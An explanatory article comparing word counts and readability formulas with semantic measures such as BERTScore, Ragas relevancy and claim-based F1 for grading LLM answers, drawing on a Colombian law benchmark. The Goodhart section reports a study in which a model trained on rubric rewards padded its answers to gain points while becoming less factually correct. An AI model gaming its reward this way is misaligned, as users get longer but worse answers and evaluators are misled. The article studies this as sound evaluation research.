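# Response Length and Readability Versus Semantic Measures as Indicators of LLM Answer Quality

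## What do surface measures and semantic measures count?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text one fragment at a time, which lets it answer questions in ordinary prose. Two good answers to the same question may have almost no phrases in common, so an answer key is little help in grading them. Researchers who compare models have to decide what to count instead.

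A surface measure is a number computed from the form of the text alone, such as an answer's word count, sentence length or number of headings. A semantic measure is a score meant to reflect what the answer says. Semantic measures cover at least three things. Similarity is closeness in meaning to a reference answer that experts wrote or approved. Relevancy is how directly the answer addresses the question. Correctness is agreement with the facts or with the reference. A relevant answer can be false, and an answer very similar to the reference can still be wrong on the most important point.

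The sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" can serve as an example for most of these measures. It is true because air pressure falls with height. Replacing "lower" with "higher" makes it false but doesn't change the number of words or syllables.

### Counting the form

Word count is the simplest surface measure. LLM developers more often count tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into frequent strings of characters. An answer therefore tends to have more tokens than words, and the same text will have different token counts in models with different tokenizers.

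Vocabulary variety is usually measured as some version of distinct words divided by total words. The mountain sentence has nine words and eight distinct ones ("a" occurs twice), so its ratio is 0.89. The ratio tends to fall as a text grows because words like "the" keep recurring, so comparing the ratios of a short answer and a long one partly compares their lengths. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) reports this ratio for texts from twelve LLMs, along with the shares of one-syllable and many-syllable words and a count of "difficult" words (those with more than two syllables or missing from a list of common words). It also reports reading time, but estimates it from word count at a standard reading speed, so it adds no information beyond word count.

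Formatting counts are the numbers of headings, bullet points, bold phrases and tables in a response. They are easy to compute because chat models mostly write in Markdown, a plain-text notation that marks headings with hash signs and bold type with asterisks.

### Readability formulas

A readability formula estimates how hard a text is to read from the length of its sentences and words. Rudolf Flesch, a campaigner for plain English, published the best-known one in 1948:

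$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. By convention 60 to 70 is plain English, and anything under 30 suits university graduates.

The second formula came out of a practical problem in the US Navy, whose training manuals were too hard for many of the sailors who had to use them. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas for Navy Enlisted Personnel*, gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test, and then nine passages each from a set of eighteen taken from the manuals, with every fifth word blanked out. A passage got the school grade at which half the readers could fill in at least 35 percent of the blanks. The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts this grade from the same two ratios that Flesch had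 used:

$$\text{Grade level} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

This is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, and its result is a US school grade, so here higher means harder.

The mountain sentence has nine words and fifteen syllables, or 1.667 syllables per word. Its Reading Ease is 206.835 − 9.135 − 141.0 = 56.7, and its grade level is 3.51 + 19.67 − 15.59 = 7.6. The usual conversion table puts a Reading Ease of 56.7 at grades ten to twelve, so two formulas with identical inputs give results about three years of school apart. Part of the gap comes from how the formulas were fitted. On the Navy passages, the new formulas gave grades about one to one and a half below the old ones. Kincaid and colleagues also wrote that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade, and their passages averaged 170 words, so a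 nine-word sentence is a very small sample. Pronouncing "temperature" with three syllables changes the scores to 66.1 and grade 6.3.

The false version, with "higher", gets the same score as the true one on both formulas, and so does the sentence with its words in reverse order. Both formulas were designed to match texts to readers, and they intentionally have no term for meaning or grammar.

Sentence length is also easy to manipulate. Kincaid and colleagues noted that a writer can lower the score just by cutting sentences in two. In LLM answers, bullet points are likely to raise the score by accident. Software that looks for end punctuation may count ten six-word bullet points without full stops as one sixty-word sentence, which makes the sentence term of the grade formula 23.4 instead of 2.3.

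The weights are specific to English, so other languages need their own. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 1,042 legal questions and used five formulas adapted to Spanish. It treats the formulas' scores as a description of style and does not use them to rank the models.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

Lexical overlap is the share of words or word sequences that an answer has in common with a reference answer. It doesn't fit neatly into either the surface or the semantic category, because a program matches only strings of letters but compares them with content that an expert chose to include.

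BLEU, a measure from machine translation, compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It calculates the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference, usually for runs of one, two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a matching word doesn't raise the score. BLEU also penalizes answers shorter than the reference. Longer answers need no separate penalty because their extra words already lower the share.

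ROUGE was developed to grade summaries. The "R" stands for "recall-oriented" because the original measures focus on how much of the human-written summaries also appears in the machine summary. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a set of measures that count the n-grams, word sequences and word pairs they share. ROUGE-1 uses single words, while ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Many evaluations now report a version of ROUGE that balances recall with precision, the share of the machine summary that also appears in the human-written ones.

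Take the true mountain sentence as the reference. The false answer, with "higher", matches it on eight of nine words and six of eight word pairs. Its BLEU score is 0.60 and its ROUGE-L recall is 0.89. Now take a correct answer in other words: "At altitude, the boiling point of water drops." It shares only "at" and "water" with the reference, and no word pair at all. Its BLEU is zero and its ROUGE-L recall 0.11. (Standard BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, where a single zero does less damage.)

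Embedding similarity is meant to credit paraphrases. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network assigns to a piece of text so that texts with similar uses get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) motivates the idea with an example in which the reference text is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although the second is clearly the better match.

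BERTScore works token by token. A language model such as BERT reads each text and assigns a vector to every token, and this vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" beside "river" differs from "bank" beside "loan". The program then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. If the reference has $m$ tokens with vectors $r_1, \dots, r_m$, and the answer has $n$ tokens with vectors $a_1, \dots, a_n$, then

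$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,\cos(r_i, a_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,\cos(r_i, a_j)$$

Recall, $R$, measures how well the answer covers each token of the reference, averaged over those tokens. Precision, $P$, measures how well the reference covers each token of the answer, averaged in the same way. The reported score is usually F1, $2PR/(P+R)$. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence.

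Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so even unrelated sentences may score well above zero. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues pair a million random sentences, take the average score $b$, and rescale each score $s$ to $(s-b)/(1-b)$. If random pairs averaged 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50. Rescaling does not change the order of the models, but a reader who does not know which version a paper used can badly misjudge a single score.

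*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das et al., 2026) uses BERTScore alongside two related measures, MoverScore and whole-text cosine similarity. MoverScore finds the smallest total change needed to turn one text's set of token vectors into the other's, so one token can match several. Whole-text cosine similarity is coarser because it averages each text's token vectors and compares only the two averages. All three measure resemblance, so a false statement can score well if it closely resembles a true one.

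The same study also ran a natural language inference test, in which a classifier labels whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Such classifiers are designed to catch conflicts like "higher" versus "lower", and most methods of scoring correctness include a similar step.

### Relevancy

The most widely used relevancy score comes from Ragas (often written RAGAS), an open-source evaluation toolkit. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which an LLM reads only the answer and writes several questions that it might be answering. An embedding model turns these questions and the real one into vectors, and the score is the average cosine similarity between each generated question and the real one. If the answer is off topic or covers only part of the question, the generated questions should be less similar to the real one.

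Manrique and colleagues describe this score as an LLM's rating of how directly an answer addresses the question. That describes its purpose fairly, but in the original definition the LLM reconstructs questions from the answer instead of rating it, and the score is the similarity between those questions and the one actually asked. As Es and colleagues state, the score doesn't measure whether the answer is true. An LLM would probably reconstruct much the same question from either version of the mountain sentence, such as "How does altitude affect the boiling point of water?", so both would get about the same score.

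### Correctness

Exact match is the strictest way to score correctness. An answer gets one point if it is identical to the key and zero otherwise. This suits multiple-choice questions, where the average score is the accuracy. Manrique and colleagues used it for 305 questions with four options each, where guessing would score about 0.25. It works poorly for free text, because an answer of "one hundred degrees Celsius" scores zero if the key is "100 °C".

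For longer answers the usual method goes claim by claim. A claim is a small statement that can be true or false by itself. An LLM splits the answer and the reference into claims, and then a second step, again by an LLM or an inference classifier, checks which claims the two have in common. Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, sorts them into true positives (TP, claims in the answer that the reference also contains), false positives (FP, claims in the answer that the reference lacks) and false negatives (FN, claims in the reference that the answer lacks). From these come

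$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer contains. F1 is high only when both are high. In the documentation's example, the answer is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the reference also includes its height of 1,000 feet, so precision is 1.0, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

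A mistake lowers F1 more than an omission does. Ragas' companion page, *Answer Correctness*, gives the example of the answer "Einstein was born in Spain in 1879" when the reference says Germany. The year counts as a true positive, Spain as a false positive, and the missing Germany as a false negative, so F1 falls to 0.5.

The term "false positive" can be slightly misleading, because it means only that a claim is absent from the reference. An answer that adds a true fact the expert left out loses as much precision as one that makes something up. The score also depends on how finely the LLM splits an answer into claims. "Einstein was a German physicist who developed relativity and contributed to quantum mechanics" can be three claims or one. If one of the three parts were wrong, precision would be two thirds with three claims, and zero with one claim and a strict checker.

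Ragas also reports answer correctness, a weighted average of the claim-based F1 and the embedding similarity between answer and reference. Manrique and colleagues used the default weights, 0.75 for F1 and 0.25 for similarity. Suppose the Einstein answer with an F1 of 0.5 has an embedding similarity of 0.9 to its reference. It then scores 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.60. An answer with the same similarity but no correct claims would still score 0.225. Because similarity contributes to the score, an answer correctness of 0.45 does not mean that 45 percent of the claims were right.

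Claims can also be checked without a reference answer if there are documents to check them against. Many systems first search a collection of documents and then have the LLM answer from the results. For these systems, Es and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of the answer's statements that the retrieved documents support. It measures precision but not recall, and it depends on the documents, so an answer can be faithful to an outdated page and still be out of date. The score also depends on how the statements are checked. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) applies the measure by testing each statement against one document at a time, so a true statement that draws on two documents may fail.

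### Judges and rubrics

An LLM judge is a language model that scores answers, or chooses between two of them, according to written instructions. Es and colleagues compared their own method with both forms. ChatGPT scored each answer from 0 to 10 in one, and chose the better of two answers in the other.

Pairwise judging, which compares two answers side by side, avoids the question of what a score of 7 means, and its results are easy to summarise as the share of comparisons that a model wins. But the result is only relative, so if both answers are wrong, one still wins unless the instructions allow a tie. The order of the answers can also sway the choice, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice, swapping the positions the second time. Whether judges also favour the longer answer is a large, separate question.

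A judge without a reference relies only on its own knowledge and tends to miss errors it would have made itself. A reference-anchored judge receives an expert's answer along with the model's. One design, in Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, has the judge rate the agreement between the two twice, swapping their positions the second time, and averages the ratings. As another precaution, Manrique and colleagues averaged the scores of two different judge models.

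A rubric makes the judge's task even more specific by listing criteria and the points for each. For the mountain question, a rubric might give two points for stating that the boiling point falls and one for naming air pressure as the cause, and subtract one for claiming that food therefore cooks faster. The false answer would get no points, and the paraphrase with almost no shared words would get two.

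The second scoring method of Manrique and colleagues follows this approach. An LLM breaks each reference answer into separate ideas once and marks some as core, so every model is scored against the same list. Without knowing which model wrote an answer, the judge records which ideas the answer covers or contradicts, classifies every legal norm it cites as correct, wrong or non-existent, and marks its legal adequacy from 1 to 5. The share of core ideas that an answer covers is a recall score, which padding cannot lower, so the separate record of contradictions and bad citations matters.

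| Measure | What it needs besides the answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words, tokens, headings | Nothing | All meaning |
| Flesch Reading Ease, Flesch-Kincaid grade | Nothing | Truth, word order, what the reader already knows |
| BLEU | Reference answer | Correct paraphrase; how much a changed word matters |
| ROUGE (recall form) | Reference answer | The same, and any error in added text |
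| BERTScore | Reference answer, embedding model | Whether a small difference in wording reverses a fact |
| Ragas relevancy | The question, an LLM, an embedding model | Truth |
| Exact match | Answer key | Partly right answers; other wordings |
| Precision, recall and F1 over claims | Reference answer, an LLM to split and check | Whether claims outside the reference are true |
| Ragas answer correctness | The same, and an embedding model | The same; resemblance alone earns some credit |
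| Ragas faithfulness | Retrieved documents, an LLM | Errors in the documents; missing content |
| Rubric grading | Rubric, a judge | Anything without a criterion |
| Pairwise LLM judge, no reference | The question, a second answer, a judge | Whether the winner is right; errors the judge shares |

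## Why can an answer get longer or more complex without getting better?

A false sentence can get the same Flesch-Kincaid grade as a true one. For example, replacing "lower" with "higher" in "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" makes the sentence false but doesn't change its grade. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) explains that some readability formulas count letters instead of syllables. Their scores change slightly here because "higher" has one more letter. The Automated Readability Index multiplies letters per word by 4.71, so it rates the false sentence about half a grade harder. That difference comes only from spelling, and in a 300-word answer the extra letter would change the grade by less than 0.02.

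A model's answer can also become more complex while its claim stays the same. "The boiling temperature of water diminishes at elevated altitudes" also has nine words and means roughly the same as the original, but its 22 syllables raise the grade from 7.6 to 16.8.

### More text, more claims

Length is a harder case because extra words often bring extra information. Suppose an expert's reference answer has ten points. A short answer makes four claims, all of which match the reference. A long answer makes twenty claims, eight of which match.

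| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 4 | 20 |
| Claims that match | 4 | 8 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The long answer has twice the recall of the short one but only 40% of its precision. The short answer's F1 score is only slightly higher.

That narrow win is fragile. If each matching claim covers a different point of the reference, F1 simplifies to

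$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{n+m}$$

where $c$ is the number of matching claims, $n$ the number of claims in the answer and $m$ the number of points in the reference. It follows that a batch of added claims raises F1 whenever the share that match is more than half the current F1. For the short answer this bar is 0.29. The long answer's sixteen extra claims include four that match, a share of 0.25, which is just too low. One more match would have lifted its F1 to 0.60 and reversed the verdict. And because F1 can't exceed 1, the bar is never above one half, so a model can sometimes improve its F1 by adding claims that are mostly wrong.

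Evaluators who have no list of reference points can calculate recall with a method that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2024 and *FactCorrector* (2026) restates. They divide the number of supported claims by a target number $K$ and cap the result at 1. Choosing $K$ is in effect deciding how long a good answer should be. With $K = 4$, the short answer gets an F1 of 1.0 and the long one gets 0.57. With $K = 20$, the long answer scores higher, at 0.40 to the short one's 0.33.

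Real models also rank differently depending on the measure. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) compared six models on 200 prompts that call for long factual answers. They measured precision as the share of claims that retrieved web pages supported. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact in the reference set. It had the highest recall (44.4 percent) and the lowest precision (28.6 percent), and came fourth on F1. GPT-4o-mini made about five claims per fact, had almost the same recall (42.6 percent), and came first on both precision and F1. Most of the claims that failed the precision check lacked support, and far fewer contradicted the evidence, so some of the failed claims were probably true.

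A longer answer can contain a larger share of wrong claims. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for biographies of 183 people, varying only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at about 500.

The researchers then looked for the cause. Planting an error in the first sentence of a biography did not make the rest less accurate, and putting more text on another topic before the section they checked did not lower that section's accuracy. But accuracy was lower when the model stayed on one topic. When it wrote 400 words each on a person's early life and career, 86.0 percent of the claims were correct, compared with 88.3 percent when it split each 400-word answer between the two topics. Zhao and colleagues call this "facts exhaustion":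 the model gives its most reliable facts first, then fills the remaining space with less reliable ones.

The drop is small, though. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the words, the 500-word biographies contain almost five times as many true claims as the 100-word ones. Nearly 90 percent of the added claims are true, compared with 25 percent in the ten-point example. For a reader who wants a full biography, the long version is probably the better answer.

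Smaller models seem to lose more accuracy as their answers get longer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested sixteen smaller models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model got five factual questions about a topic one at a time, and then all five in a single request. Almost all the models did better on the separate questions. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3 percent on the first fact requested to 30.1 percent on the fifth.

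### Words that add no claims

The nine-word answer "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" can be padded to 30 words: "Great question! You asked whether altitude affects the boiling point of water. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Please note that exact figures can vary with conditions." The longer version still has only one claim worth checking, so precision, recall and F1 should not change unless the LLM that splits the answer into claims counts the caveat as a separate claim.

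*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) measured this kind of padding in 76 models. The researchers wrote 304 prompts that need only a brief reply, and gave each a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest one that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score is the number of characters it writes beyond that. The extra text included restated questions, stock openings and generic caveats. The researchers did not check whether the answers were right, because they chose prompts that almost any chat model can handle, so the scores measure only padding.

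The amount of padding depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.2 typically wrote 190 characters too many when the input was vague or meaningless and the best reply was a short request to clarify, about 50 too many on factual questions, and 21 too many on one-line coding tasks. An evaluator therefore can't correct for padding by subtracting a fixed amount from the length of each response.

Hedging also sometimes adds useful information. In an answer about painkillers, "unless you take blood thinners" may be the most important claim, but it adds no more to the word count than any other five words.

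### Questions that one fact settles

For some questions, a longer answer can't be more correct. Borisov and colleagues give the example of asking for the largest planet in the solar system, where the minimal sufficient answer is "Jupiter". GPT-3.5-Turbo, the oldest of the four models they show, answered with that one word. DeepSeek-v3.2 added the planet's diameter, mass and composition, the Great Red Spot, and a closing sentence that repeated the answer.

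Unlike in the twenty-claim answer, the added facts here were true, but one word had already answered the question. The extra facts may even lower a claim-based score. If the reference contains only "Jupiter" and an answer makes five true claims, including that one, precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33.

Every question has some point past which more text cannot make the answer more correct. That point comes much sooner for "Which planet is largest?" than for "How did the planets form?", and averaging length over a mixed set of questions hides this difference. A reader may still enjoy extra detail, such as a mention of Jupiter's Great Red Spot, and Borisov and colleagues admit that choosing the minimal answer involves some judgement.

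### Shared causes

Length and correctness can still be correlated across many answers. Suppose a strong model averages 300 words and gets 80 percent of questions right, while a weak model averages 100 words and gets 50 percent right. When we combine their answers, the longer ones are right more often. But the answers are both longer and more often right because the model is stronger, and telling the weak model to write 300 words won't give it the strong model's knowledge.

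Question difficulty can have a similar effect in the opposite direction. Borisov and colleagues cite earlier research in which models wrote more when they were uncertain. Hard questions would then get long, wrong answers, and length would look harmful even if shortening the answers fixed no mistakes.

A shared cause can even reverse the sign of a correlation, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical questions, with a rubric score as the reward. When they pooled all prompts and stages of training, answers with higher scores seemed to contain as many wrong claims as others, or fewer. Hard prompts produced this pattern because they led to both low scores and many errors. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages, higher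 scores went with more wrong claims (a weak correlation of 0.18). The share of claims that were wrong barely changed with the score, so the extra errors came mostly from making more claims.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that after three wrong facts in a row in a long answer, accuracy on the next fact fell from 45 percent to 24 percent. They interpreted this as evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. But half of their topics came from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, so a run of errors may just mean that the model knows little about the topic. Of the two studies, only the one by Zhao and colleagues tests whether one mistake causes the next. They planted an error, and later accuracy held up. Their model was much larger, however, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

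### When length is a valid proxy, and why it stops being one

Medical researchers have long worried about this problem, because trials often measure a convenient marker in place of the outcome that matters. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Patients with more of these irregular beats were more likely to die of heart disease, so the drug looked beneficial and was approved. In later trials, it raised the risk of cardiac death.

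A surface measure such as word count can indicate which of two answers is better only if whatever raises the measure also raises the quality. Word count meets this condition when the question needs many points, neither answer covers them all, and the extra length comes from covering more of them correctly. A correlation between length and quality in past data can't establish that the condition holds for new answers, because they may be long for a different reason.

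Critics of readability formulas pointed out decades before chatbots that a text's score can improve without the text becoming easier to understand. *Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) lists the conditions under which a formula is valid. One is that the text is "honestly written", meaning that the writer was trying to communicate rather than satisfy the formula. Its example is a schoolbook sentence explaining that a burned tree heals its wounds by growing new bark. To lower the score, an editor split it into two sentences, one about the tree healing its wounds and one about it growing new bark. The sentences are shorter, but readers now have to infer that the new bark heals the wounds.

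The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". When nobody rewards length, a writer who produces more text often has more to say. Once length is rewarded, the easiest way to earn the reward is to restate the question, add caveats and include facts that nobody asked for, since none of that takes any further knowledge of the subject. Answers are then long for different reasons than before, so the correlation between length and quality weakens.

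Padding is an example of "causal Goodhart", in which, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the link between measure and goal isn't causal, so changing one may not change the other. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains "extremal Goodhart", in which the link holds over the usual range but fails outside it. This could happen when a user asks for 2,000 words about someone on whom the model has only 200 words' worth of reliable facts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, as is mostly the case with empty preamble, from a strong form, in which it does harm, as when the model invents facts.

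Readability scores are easy to manipulate. In *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) inserted a full stop at a random place in every sentence produced by a program that simplifies news articles. The Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 5.0 to 1.4. Human editors who try to improve the score do less obvious damage, but they may not help readers either. In an experiment by Tom Duffy and Paula Kabance, described in UXmatters' *Readability Formulas* (2019), shorter sentences and simpler words made a text score up to six grades easier, but readers understood it no better.

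Answers can get longer even when length is not the training target. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to earn rubric points, a semantic measure, and its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90 percent of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9 percent was for avoiding errors and unwanted content. A longer answer therefore had more chances to earn points and would lose few for errors. Three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 86 percent of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78 percent when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and about one point lower overall. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the judges were all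 LLMs and the team ran each training setup only once, but all three judges agreed on their direction.

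## What happens when the same answers are scored by every measure at once?

Most studies use only one or two of these measures, so when two studies disagree, it is hard to tell whether the disagreement comes from the measures or the answers. In their October 2026 benchmark on Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues scored one set of answers for length, readability, word overlap, similarity of meaning, relevancy and correctness. Relevancy did not indicate which models were more correct, but word count ranked them fairly well.

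### The questions and the answers

Law students at the Universidad de los Andes and the project's legal team wrote 1,084 questions on ten areas of Colombian law. Reviewers rejected 42 and edited most of the others. Of the 1,042 that remained, 305 are multiple choice. The other 737 need an answer in prose: 682 "semi-open" questions ask for something short and specific, such as the date a treaty took effect, and 55 open questions describe a case to analyse. Each of the 737 has an expert's reference answer.

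Fifteen models answered every question once, without internet access, producing 11,055 prose answers. The models ranged from recent systems such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to older ones such as Command R. The main score was Ragas answer correctness (three quarters claim-based F1, one quarter embedding similarity), averaged over two LLM judges, GLM 5.2 and GPT-4.1.

No model averaged more than 0.451 on correctness, although the best one got 90.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions right. About 39 percent of individual answers scored below 0.3 and only 6 percent scored above 0.7. Even the strongest models gave many poor answers.

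### How closely each measure follows correctness

The table reports Spearman's rank correlations. A value of 1 means two measures rank the models (or answers) in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Range of model averages | Correlation with correctness across 15 models | Across 11,055 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.577 to 0.905 | 0.94 | does not apply |
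| Answer length | 72 to 150 words | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.699 to 0.717 | 0.68 | not reported |
| Relevancy | 0.732 to 0.824 | −0.46 | 0.08 |

The 0.68 for BERTScore is a calculation from the published model averages, and the other correlations are the researchers' own.

The fifteen models' BERTScores are all within 0.018 of each other, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the measure does little to tell the models apart. This may slightly understate its usefulness. Zhang and colleagues point out that a narrow range makes BERTScores hard to interpret but doesn't stop them from ranking systems. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, the model with the higher BERTScore also has higher correctness in 78 and lower correctness in 21. The other six pairs tie.

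Still, these differences in BERTScore are too small to justify choosing one particular model over another. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B tie at 0.712, although their correctness scores are 0.447 and 0.340. A BERTScore of about 0.7 also doesn't show that an answer is correct. In the Greek exam benchmark *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a completely wrong mathematics answer got 0.70. BERTScore's ability to rank models may also come partly from length. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) found that one version of BERTScore seemed to separate models until they controlled for length.

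Relevancy did much worse. In 70 of the 105 pairs, the model with the higher relevancy has the lower correctness. The negative correlation could be due to chance, since unrelated measures would produce one at least this strong about 8 percent of the time (p = 0.08). But a useful measure of correctness should have a clearly positive correlation with it, and relevancy shows no sign of one.

These correlations are rough because they come from only fifteen models. A standard approximation gives 95 percent intervals of about 0.4 to 0.9 for length, 0.2 to 0.9 for BERTScore and −0.8 to 0.1 for relevancy. That is too imprecise to tell whether length or BERTScore is the better guide, but both look better than relevancy.

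None of the simple measures helps much in judging a single answer. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.21 would mean that the longer of two random answers is the more correct one about 57 percent of the time. The longer answer would be the more relevant one about 53 percent of the time. A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time in either case.

### Two models side by side

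Qwen2.5 72B wrote the shortest answers on average and Claude Opus 4.5 the longest.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 72B | Claude Opus 4.5 | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | 0.340 | 0.428 | Opus |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.672 | 0.869 | Opus |
| Average length | 72 words | 150 words | Opus |
| BERTScore | 0.712 | 0.714 | Opus, by 0.002 |
| Relevancy | 0.824 | 0.742 | Qwen2.5 |

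Opus is almost certainly the better model on Colombian law. It leads by 20 points on multiple choice, which can be scored without judging prose. An evaluator who used only word counts would have picked Opus. One who used BERTScores would also have picked it, but by a margin too small to trust. One who used relevancy scores would have picked Qwen2.5, which had the highest relevancy of all fifteen models. One who preferred easy reading would probably have picked Qwen2.5 too, because Opus wrote some of the densest prose in the study.

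Qwen2.5 scores lower overall, but it will still have given the better answer to many questions. The gap in correctness is 0.088, while the scores of single answers within any one model have a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.21.

### Why relevancy did worse than a word count

Relevancy depends on how well an LLM can reconstruct the question from the answer alone. The Ragas documentation page *Response Relevancy* gives the example question "Where is France and what is its capital?" An LLM given the answer "France is in western Europe" will generate questions about France's location but not its capital, so the score drops.

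The method is reasonably good at detecting that kind of gap. Es and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 50 questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to be incomplete, and asked people which answer was more relevant. The score matched their choice on 78 percent of the pairs.

Answer relevancy can't detect a wrong fact. One question in the Colombian benchmark is which article of the law lists the requirements for becoming a conciliator, a person who helps the parties to a dispute settle it. The answer is Article 28 of Law 2220 of 2022. An answer of "Article 27" has the same number of words and should lead an LLM to guess the same question, so its relevancy should barely change. The average correctness on this question was 0.09.

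Mistakes of this kind were common. On a subset of 350 questions, a separate LLM judge checked 5,140 citations of numbered laws and rulings. It found that 53.2 percent were correct, 45.2 percent pointed to a real law or ruling that didn't support the claim, and 1.6 percent pointed to one that doesn't exist. GPT-5.4 got 90.3 percent of its citations right and Nemotron 49B got 23.1 percent, but their relevancy scores were close, at 0.792 and 0.778.

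The fact that relevancy can't detect errors would explain a near-zero correlation with correctness, but not a negative one. If the correlation really is negative, the most likely explanation is that relevancy falls when an answer includes more than was asked for. For example, one benchmark question is about when the free trade agreement between Colombia and the United States entered into force. A bare date would score almost perfectly on relevancy, even with the wrong year. An answer that also names the law that approved the treaty and the ruling that upheld that law may lead an LLM to generate questions about laws and rulings, which would lower its relevancy score. The expert's reference answer includes those details, so adding them can raise correctness while lowering relevancy.

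The models also stayed on topic almost all the time, so there were few off-topic answers for the relevancy measure to detect. Much of the remaining variation in relevancy scores may therefore reflect how much detail each model added. Relevancy might be a considerably better indicator of answer quality on a test where weak models go off topic or skip half of the question.

### Why length is still not a measure of quality

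The correctness score itself gives longer answers an advantage. The reference answer to the treaty question makes about seven claims, one of which is the date. A model that gives only the correct date matches one claim out of seven, for an F1 of 0.25. Suppose another model gets the date wrong but adds three correct claims about the legislation. Three of its four claims match the reference, for an F1 of 0.55. The longer answer scores more than twice as high, even though the user wanted only the date and the answer gets it wrong.

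Low scores make this advantage larger, because added claims raise F1 whenever the share that match exceeds half the current F1. An answer with a correctness score of 0.340, the average for Qwen2.5, and an embedding similarity of 0.7 has an F1 of 0.22. Adding claims would raise its F1 even if only one in eight matched. The others might be wrong, or true but left out by the expert.

Manrique and colleagues give a second reason for the correlation: stronger models write more. The multiple-choice results support this. Only the chosen letter counted there, so writing at length could not raise a model's score, yet the three wordiest models the paper names (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) took the top three places. The correctness score also agrees closely with multiple-choice accuracy, which would be hard to explain if the score mostly rewarded wordiness.

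Ranking those three models by length puts them in the wrong order. Opus wrote the most, at 150 words, but had the lowest correctness, while GPT-5.4 wrote 137 words and had the highest.

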